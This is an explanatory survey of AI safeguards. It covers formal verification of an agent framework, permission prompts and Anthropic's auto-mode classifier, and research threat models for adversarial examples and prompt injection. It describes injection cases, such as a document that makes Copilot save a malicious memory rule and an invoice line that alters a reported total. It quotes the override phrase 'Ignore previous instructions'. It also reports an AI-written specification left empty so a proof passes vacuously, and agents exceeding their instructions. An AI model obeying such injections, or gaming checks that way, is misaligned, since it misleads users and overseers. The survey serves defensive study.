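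In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), three of the 130 specialists commented that hardware companies had virtually no gap between research and practice. Chips suit formal methods unusually well. A manufacturer often cannot repair a circuit after selling it, and Intel paid for the replacements itself, so b in the condition for adoption was high. The specification was also easy to agree on. De Millo and colleagues accepted that specifications for algorithms can stay the same for centuries, and division is a good example.

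Railways are another early success. In *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain*, Basile, ter Beek and colleagues report many successful applications, though they found little structured information about industrial use. Signalling probably suits proof for similar reasons. A rule such as "never let two trains onto the same stretch of track" fits in a sentence and rarely changes, and people can die if the system breaks it.

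The best-documented proof of a complete piece of software is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. The ratio in De Millo and colleagues' joking, imaginary example was 67, about two and a half times as high.

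The project took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2009) attributes 12 of them to proving the kernel correct and 10 to building the tools and theory, while the first version of the C code took two weeks. Heiser estimated that a repeat would take six person-years, compared with four to six for building a kernel traditionally. The slides also compare a cost of $6 million with $87 million for a demanding conventional security certification. But $87 million is exactly $10,000 per line of C, so it looks like a rule-of-thumb estimate rather than an actual bill.

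Testing found 16 bugs in the seL4 microkernel. Verification found about 460 more, with 160 in the C code and about 150 each in the design and the specification. About a third of the errors were in the specification that the code was supposed to match. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs and to the kernel's enforcement of access rights.

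### Quick returns at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing business, got useful results with far less work. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes engineers who wrote specifications in TLA+, a language Lamport developed. A TLA+ specification describes a system's design rather than its code. A tool called a model checker then works through every possible order of events in a small version of the system, including crashes, lost messages and restarts.

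Newcombe first dismissed formal methods as suitable only for tiny problems, but changed his mind after another researcher used one to find serious bugs in a well-known distributed system. Colleagues were too busy to pursue the idea until Rath needed to be sure that DynamoDB, a new database, would not lose customers' data. Rath had already tested the design heavily and written informal proofs. He learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker then found a bug that could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order. It found three bugs in all, and reproducing them took sequences of up to 35 steps.

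By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and engineers could learn it and get useful results in two to three weeks. But the model checker finds only the kinds of error that engineers set it to check for. In one case, it missed a bug that could stop a system from making progress, because the engineers had not included a check for progress.

The early users were probably unusually keen. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 update by Brooker and Desai, reports that many engineers outside the first teams struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS turned to P, a language that describes a system as a set of machines that send each other messages, which is how its engineers already described their systems. In 2023, AWS added a tool that checks logs from running systems against the P specification. This helps with an old weakness of design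 checking, that the finished code may not follow the design.

AWS reserves full proof for critical boundaries, such as the code that decides who may access a customer's data. For Cedar, its language for access rules, engineers proved properties of a version written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Customers use a Rust version, which AWS tests by comparing its answers with those of the Dafny version.

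Formal methods also made some AWS products faster. Engineers are more willing to make a risky change when they can check it, and they used a formal model of the Aurora database to work out how to cut a common operation from two network round trips to one and a half. Such gains are valuable even if no disaster would have occurred without formal methods, which makes the methods much easier to justify to a manager.

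### The barriers that experts name

The specialists in the 2020 survey could each choose up to 12 reasons why industry does not use formal methods more widely. These are some of the results:

| Barrier | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Methods do not fit into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
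| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Too costly, with no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Methods focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |

Nearly all of these people had built careers on formal methods, so they may have been too ready to blame the engineers. But the experience at AWS supports what they said about the learning curve, and they were also hard on their own tools. *Formal Methods* (2020) is harsher, describing the overwhelming majority of tools as research prototypes that work only in some circumstances. The experts disagreed about who should improve the tools, with 38.5% wanting academics to build usable ones and 36.2% thinking universities should stop at prototypes and leave the rest to industry.

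The list of 17 barriers omits the difficulty of deciding what a system should do. That omission may be reasonable for a chip or a railway signal, but for an AI model this difficulty is the main problem.

### Why guarantees weaken as models grow

Certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a neural network's classification, is the best-known attempt to prove something about the network itself. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range in which each pixel of an image may vary, calculates the range of every value in the next layer, and continues through the network to the output. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for "dog", no permitted change can make the network classify the image as a dog instead of a cat.

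The method does not track which values move together, so its ranges can be too wide. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer calculates x + y and x − y. Each result lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them and gets 2x, which also lies between −2 and 2. The method gives a range of −4 to 4, because it ignores the fact that x + y and x − y can never both equal 2. Every two layers of this kind double the error, so after 20 layers the range is 1,024 times too wide and the guarantee is useless. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this usually makes it less accurate.

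An exact calculation would avoid the problem but would take too long. A network with 300 units that can each be on or off has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, and large models have millions of units.

Randomised smoothing copes better with large networks because it doesn't look inside them. It runs a classifier on many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

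R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, R is about 1.16. That is a limit on the total change, measured as a straight-line distance. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical small colour image, it allows each to change by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 256 usual brightness levels. The classifier may also have to run thousands of times for each input, an overhead far beyond anything in the history of memory protection.

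Proving that a vision system tolerates pixel changes up to some limit, even a generous one, may address the wrong danger. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of US researchers, notes that practical threats to such a system are things like rain, fog and altered objects, not tiny changes to pixels.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes newer methods that put an upper bound on how often a language model fails. These methods work on large models, but the bound holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. For example, if 10,000 conversations drawn at random from that distribution produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Attackers do not choose their messages at random, so the bound gives little evidence of how the model would do against them.

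### Nobody can write the specification for "harmless"

The deeper obstacle is writing the specification, which faster computers would not remove. The cash machine needed only a few lines, but a specification for a harmless chatbot would have to sort every possible answer into allowed and forbidden. *Science of Safe AI* finds no single concise definition of safety and says that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. It also notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them.

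Sometimes the text does not contain the information needed to decide, as with the attack commands in Hugging Face's log. A simpler rule, such as "never give dangerous help", has the same gap as the first specification for the cash machine, because a model that refuses every request satisfies the rule.

A developer could instead use a classifier as the specification and try to prove that the model never writes an answer the classifier would flag. The proof would inherit all of the classifier's mistakes. It would also be mostly pointless, since running the classifier on every answer blocks the same answers without a proof.

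### Proving the software around a model

Moon and Varshney avoid the problem by verifying the ordinary software that carries out the model's actions, rather than the model itself. Their test case is PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents, which they set up so that an agent can act only by choosing one of four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

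The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may return any of the permitted types of action at any moment, including the worst possible one. It then goes as follows:

1. Write a simplified version of the framework and prove that no sequence of actions can make it break the policy.
2. Prove that the detailed version starts in a state that matches the simplified one.
3. Prove that, whatever action the model chooses, each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified version and has a matching effect on the outside world.

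The detailed version therefore can never break the policy either. If a malicious web page persuades an agent to request a password file outside its workspace, the framework blocks the request. As with CaMeL's policies, the protection does not depend on the model's judgement.

The guarantee doesn't cover lying or manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean. It also covers only effects that pass through the four actions, so a flaw in the operating system could let the agent bypass them. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it. Because of this risk, they recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox.

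The list of approved tools matters most. If it includes a tool that runs any command, the agent can do nearly anything and still obey the policy. Coding agents usually need such a tool, so the method works best for agents with narrow jobs. Moon and Varshney have not yet extended it to the larger frameworks that many companies use.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then checked the proof for each path through the software in under three seconds. The model that wrote the safety rules had no access to the code, so it could not just describe what the code already did. De Millo and colleagues set the same condition in 1979, writing that a proof has value only if the program and its specification have independent origins.

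In an experiment without this barrier, one agent stored its data in a form that did not fit the template for the safety rules. A model with access to the code detected the mismatch and left the relevant field empty. The rule about that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to, so it protected nothing. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the project's automatic quality checks.

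### What AI-written proofs change

AI models wrote the proofs for PocketFlow, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe rapid advances in AI proof more generally. They point out that nobody has to trust the models that write such proofs, because a small program with no AI in it can check the proofs.

This targets the largest part of the effort behind seL4, the 12 person-years spent proving the kernel correct. It also weakens the old objection about change, since a team that can produce a new proof with little effort can do so after every revision. Integration effort was the main barrier to using full proof in ordinary products, and it should now fall sharply for programs with a good specification.

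But a proof needs a settled statement to prove. Mathematics often supplies one. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and a mathematician can quickly check that a formal version means the same. Software rarely comes with a statement this clear. A proof about a C program also needs an exact account of what C code does. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that no language for specifying this is remotely as well established as C itself, and that the existing accounts of such foundations each took a substantial group of researchers many years.

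Brooker and Desai expect AI to help developers write specifications. Someone still has to judge whether a draft specifies the right behaviour, since the empty rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment passed every automatic check. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod suggest starting with a partial specification in an ordinary programming language and using it to test the software automatically. If a test result doesn't match the specification, either the software or the specification is wrong. The developer can attempt a proof later if the stakes justify it.

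Testing cannot reveal a rule that nobody thought of. An agent with an approved email tool could send one customer's records to another customer, and a proof that it uses only approved tools would still be correct.

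## Work asked of users and developers: usable security and AI permission prompts

Many safeguards protect people only if they do something themselves, such as encrypt a message, check a web address or approve an AI agent's next action. This work is part of U in the condition for adoption. Companies can easily overlook it because users do it unpaid.

### Testing PGP on ordinary email users

PGP is a program that encrypts email. Each user has a public key, which other people use to lock messages to that user, and a private key, which unlocks them. By the late 1990s the encryption was strong, and version 5.0 had an attractive interface. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether people could use the program.

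"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" tested the encryption program PGP on 12 experienced email users. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. They had 90 minutes, the manuals and occasional emails from the experimenter, who posed as the colleagues. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted messages with their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read them. Another created a set of keys for each colleague.

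Twelve people are too few for a precise failure rate, and one colleague's older type of key made the task harder. But the participants also had help and a reason to keep trying. Whitten and Tygar point out that people normally sit down to send email, not to manage their security, and may give up if security is too annoying. In a similar 2015 test of Mailvelope, a newer PGP program, nine of ten pairs failed. Only one of those nine managed to exchange public keys, according to BuzzFeed News.

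### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

The usual response to such failures was to educate users. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users were right to reject most security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks did.

One example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake site collects people's passwords. Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year. Divided among 180 million online adults, that is 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A minute a day spent reading addresses adds up to about six hours a year. At twice the minimum wage, that time would be worth $15.9 billion across all 180 million adults, about 265 times the losses.

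Herley also assumed that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and that each victim spends ten hours clearing up, which adds time worth $96 million to the money lost. Even if checking addresses prevented all phishing, it would have to take each user under 0.6 seconds a day to cost less than these combined losses.

The weakest part of the calculation is the $60 million, which is what phishing cost when some people were already being careful. If everybody stopped checking, losses would presumably rise. Nobody knows by how much, but they would have to rise enormously to justify spending a minute a day on checking.

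Herley also examined browser warnings about certificates, the files browsers use to verify a website's identity. He found no evidence that a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates, while phishing sites rarely used certificates at all. However, Herley thought attackers avoided certificates because a bad one would trigger a warning. The warnings may therefore have prevented some attacks, but nobody could count them.

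*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested users' rationality with real money. The researchers gave 150 online workers simulated bank accounts worth up to $5 and told them the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account. The workers could reduce the risk by using login codes sent by text message. More than half made the best choice when the researchers included the value of the workers' time.

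That result is weak evidence of rationality because, with only two options, a coin toss would also have been right about half the time. But people turned on the codes more often when the risk was higher. At medium risk, the share making the best choice rose from 58% in the first round to 69% in the second. People also tended to repeat their first choice, which suggests that an initial setting can have a lasting effect.

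### When the harm falls on strangers

Herley's calculation works less well when a careless user puts other people at risk. Criminals hijack home computers, often without the owners noticing, and combine them into botnets, networks that send spam or attack websites. *It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates of 6 to 24 million hijacked computers in 2009. An owner bears little of the harm, so b is small for the owner, as it can be for a company.

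Christin and colleagues offered online workers money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. Of the people who viewed the offer, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% ran it for a dollar. Half of the downloads were set to trigger a prompt in newer versions of Windows asking whether to give the program control of the computer, but the prompt had no observable effect.

The program was harmless, but the workers had no way to know that. They had clicked through a consent form for a research study, which may have reassured some of them, though a criminal could have copied such a form.

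Ignoring advice can therefore be sensible for each user and still bad for everyone else. More education would not change that, because it asks people to do work that benefits strangers.

### Encryption that users do not have to switch on

The messaging service WhatsApp took this work away from its users. In April 2016, WhatsApp (2016) announced that it had turned on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, for more than a billion people. The app creates and exchanges the keys itself and encrypts messages automatically, as the participant had thought PGP did. moxie0 (2016), in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*, describes a year of engineering to bring the encryption to seven phone systems. Before the change, according to the digital rights group EFF, the users of such encryption were mainly hobbyists, whistleblowers and people with trade secrets.

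Instagram, which Meta also owns, made end-to-end encryption optional. Wicho (2026), in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, reports that it was off by default and unavailable in many places. Instagram decided to remove it from 8 May 2026, saying that very few people used it. Wicho doubts that explanation, and Lovejoy (2026), in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*, notes that Meta had for years called the work technically challenging. Low use of a setting that is off by default is weak evidence of whether people want the protection.

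Website encryption spread in a similar way. In 2009, Herley wrote that the vast majority of web content was unencrypted. Website owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. In 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through software that can obtain, install and renew them automatically. In 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure". The share of pages that Firefox loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to more than 80% by 2020.

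These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Chrome label probably worked mainly by motivating website owners, who did not want visitors to see it and could now remove it for free. Under the older certificate warnings, visitors were expected to deal with a problem that only the owner could fix.

Passkeys do something similar for passwords. A passkey is a secret key that a user's device or password manager stores and will use only on the site it belongs to. A user on a fake banking site cannot hand it over by mistake, so the software does the checking that Herley estimated would cost $15.9 billion a year. By May 2024, people had used passkeys on more than 400 million Google accounts. But passwords remain common, partly because every website has to add support for passkeys and give people who lose their devices another way to log in.

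### Permission prompts in coding agents

AI agents brought back the practice of asking users for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

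People can approve nearly every command and still be reviewing carefully. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people review commands. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

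The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session still fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

Many users were already avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. People who turn off a safeguard would be safer with a weaker one that they left on.

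Claude Code also has a sandbox, which provides strong protection without constant permission prompts. Users make fewer decisions, but harder ones, because they have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network can break it.

### Replacing the prompts with automatic checks

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review, and Chrome's agent asks the user only at sensitive steps.

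Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which compares them with what the user has asked for. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, and a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use those explanations to get an action approved.

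When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and approved only six that the testers stopped. But those commands were clearly dangerous. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

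In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's history, and the classifier has to infer a preference that the user already knows. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

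Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the check, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so the test is a poor way to compare the two companies, but it suggests that automatic checks can help.

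Auto mode's classifier uses extra computing, and in August Anthropic stopped charging individual and team customers for it. In the condition for adoption, U fell and R rose for Anthropic. The company also has a commercial reason to accept this, because agents that do not stop to ask permission can work for hours and are more useful to customers.

When the provider uses a classifier to make the decision, user fatigue no longer affects it, and everyone who uses the classifier benefits when Anthropic improves it. But an attacker who finds a way past the classifier can try the same method on every customer. Users also depend on the provider to keep the protection. Instagram, for example, removed encryption from people who had turned it on.

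### Developers who build on someone else's model

Programmers have trouble with security tools too. For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 256 Python programmers encryption tasks and one of five code libraries to use. Simpler libraries helped by offering fewer unsafe settings, but poor documentation and missing examples still led to mistakes. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the programmer wrongly believed it was secure.

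Developers who build products on other companies' AI models face a similar problem, because they must choose and configure many safeguards themselves. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed another 86. In the survey, 96% rated checking the data used to train the original model as very or extremely important. Yet only three of the 18 interviewees described examining the contents of any dataset, and eight said they relied on their model suppliers to follow good safety practice.

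The interviewees may have done more than they mentioned, and they were different people from the survey respondents. But they were probably more interested in safety than most developers, since only 13 of the 667 people the researchers contacted through Hugging Face took part. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own network.

Their methods varied widely. Seven filtered what went into or came out of the model, and one described testing a model by asking it a few randomly chosen questions. In the survey, the highest-rated obstacles were poor documentation and a shortage of staff. One interviewee said that "you don't have any specialist for the AI safety".

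The survey respondents gave their lowest importance rating to irresponsible or unintended use of their software. Gao and colleagues classified 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures and found this kind of use in 30.9% of them. The database also covers systems these developers had not built, such as self-driving cars, so the comparison is only rough evidence that they underestimate this risk.

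Better defaults would help companies that have no safety specialist. When auto mode became the default for individuals and teams, customers who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to switch it on. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too. The delay is reasonable for a large company with a security team, but a small company may never look for the setting.

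Some decisions have to stay with the company that builds the product. One of the developers described people using software for medical purposes it was not certified for. The model's supplier could not have blocked those requests by default without also blocking them in certified medical products, where they may be acceptable.

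## Research tests that do not match real use

A safeguard can do well in a published test and still fail in a product, because the test assumed the wrong attacker, the wrong attacks or the wrong kind of user data. Researchers have documented this problem longest in work on adversarial examples, which began years before today's work on jailbreaks. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photo of a cat changed so that a classifier labels it a dog.

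### The standard threat model

In the usual mathematical version, a classifier f gives an input x its correct label y. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The second condition keeps the total change below a limit ε, which researchers usually set so low that a person would hardly notice it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of the model and can find x′ by computing a gradient, which shows how the model's scores would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker nudges all the pixels in the most damaging direction and repeats the process. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers.

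*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes how altering test images became the "standard" threat model. Most researchers called a network robust if it still classified a certain percentage of the altered images correctly. The paper found it unclear how this definition applied to vision systems in real use, or to models that do not handle images.

For many products, the standard threat model overstates the attacker's access to the AI model and understates how much the attacker can change the input. Few criminals have a full copy of the model they want to fool, but a criminal who builds a fake banking site can change anything on the page, by any amount, as long as visitors still believe the site is real.

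### What attackers did instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone outside research used adversarial examples or gradients to attack AI systems. They found no such cases in a public database of AI incidents. They also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, attackers had used simple tricks known for decades.

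This is better evidence that simple tricks work than that nobody uses complex ones. The 9,000 samples were those the detector classified with low confidence. It would have classified a highly effective adversarial page as safe with high confidence, so no expert would have looked at it. The researchers themselves say of gradient attacks that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

Real attackers also have to get past a whole system, not just a model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The top layers blocked attacks at scale, including the repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. Deep learning was most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reached. Spammers also did not learn the verdict immediately, so they could not easily tell which change had worked.

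Research papers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, and Apruzzese and colleagues used a 2021 contest to show why this can mislead. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal would probably rather send 288 extra queries than spend more days working. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that the researchers reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

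### How much access companies give

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box attack by outsiders, while 34.6% described one open to black-box attack. The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send, which the researchers compared with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

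| Queries | Published attacks that needed this many (of 11) | Practitioners whose systems allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. Most of the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and few companies set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and these add up to 24% of the sample. The mismatch is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

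The gap was clearer for poisoning, where an attacker tampers with training data. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data. At most about 11% of practitioners took that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider might reach it, and nearly a third took none from such sources.

The survey took place in mid-2023 and left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Academic assumptions about attackers' access fit today's chatbots better. Anyone can send many queries to a public chatbot, and anyone who downloads an open model has the full copy that a white-box attack requires. The assumption that attackers make only small changes to an input still does not fit jailbreaks.

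### Prompt injections on the public web

Research on prompt injection may be ahead of attackers. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a huge archive of public web pages, for instructions aimed at AI systems. As quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, without the advanced strategies described in recent papers. Some pages tried to make an agent delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these simple attacks were unlikely to succeed.

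The malicious pages became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

A scan like this would miss the most dangerous attacks. The archive skips pages that require a login and does not contain private email, where an attacker would probably target a particular company.

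Google also had trouble with false positives. Many of the injections its early scans detected were harmless examples, such as those in research papers. A company choosing a filter would want to know whether the filter can stop crude attacks without blocking articles about prompt injection, and a test made up of clever attacks would not measure that.

### Defences that pass fixed tests

Some tests have the opposite problem and are too easy. A fixed benchmark is a list of attacks written before the defence existed, but real attackers can study the defence first. Researchers who have done the same have broken most of the defences they tried, including many that had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) warns that this also applies to agents, so a company that picks a defence by its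 benchmark score may pick one that fails.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several popular public datasets for relying on familiar attack templates, such as "Ignore previous instructions", that many filters have already learned to recognise. The harmless examples, which include short greetings and simple factual questions, are also too easy. A filter can score well on these datasets and still miss new attacks or block a long, legitimate request because it contains suspicious words.

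Even a large benchmark can cover only a few situations. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classified prompt injections by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it waits for a condition before taking effect, and then examined nine benchmarks. One contained 208,095 attacks but was built around only four scenarios. Taking the properties two at a time gives 144 possible combinations of answers, and 19 of them appeared in none of the benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations involved less common kinds of attack.

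Attacks on real products can be of kinds that are less common in research tests. In one demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein contained an attacker's instructions in visible text. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary had helped. When the user replied, Copilot saved a malicious rule in its memory that affected later conversations. A test that checked only the summary would have missed the attack.

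### New cases for an old benchmark

Chang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of test cases matters. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark CaMeL's designers had used to test it, and had a language model rewrite each one. The new instructions applied only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's request, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. For example, a line in an invoice might tell the agent to report a total of $50 instead of $500 if the user asks what is owed.

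| Setup | Successful attacks, 40 original cases | Successful attacks, 40 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no added defence | 0 | 7 |
| Luna with MELON | 0 | 8 |
| Luna with a small text classifier | 0 | 3 |
| Luna with PromptArmor | 0 | 3 |
| Luna with CaMeL | 0 | 1 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 0 | 7 |

On the original cases, Luna stopped every attack by itself, so no defence could have improved on it. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly for this reason, and the contrast would be less sharp with a weaker model. But a company that tested only the original cases would have learned nothing about which defence to buy.

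The new cases do show differences between the defences, although 40 cases are too few to rank them precisely. Eight attacks succeeded against MELON and seven with no defence, a difference that could easily be chance. The small classifier and PromptArmor each let three attacks through, but the agent completed 40% of its users' tasks with the classifier and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL was the most secure, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with it.

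The model that rewrote these attacks received the old case and the properties to add, but no information about the defences, so the attacks were not adaptive. An attacker who knew which defence was running would presumably do better.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

A safeguard can also fail because ordinary users' prompts differ from the test data. Google DeepMind had this problem when Kramár and colleagues adapted activation probes to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens would not fit in their AI chips' memory. But Gemini accepts prompts that long, and a programmer may paste in several codebases.

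To test this, researchers surrounded short requests with public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request for an attack came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 90-token request makes up one part in 10,000 of that average, so it barely changes it. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this, but 900,000 harmless tokens then give the probe 900,000 chances to raise a false alarm.

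The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It moves a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest result:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its weight, and each sum covers the ten tokens ending at position t. Harmless code elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower a harmful sentence's score. A single odd token usually counts for less, as it does with the averaging in Anthropic's probe.

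| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

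The averaging probe looks somewhat worse than the others but usable on short prompts, and it is worthless on long ones. A paper that tested only short prompts could reasonably have recommended it.

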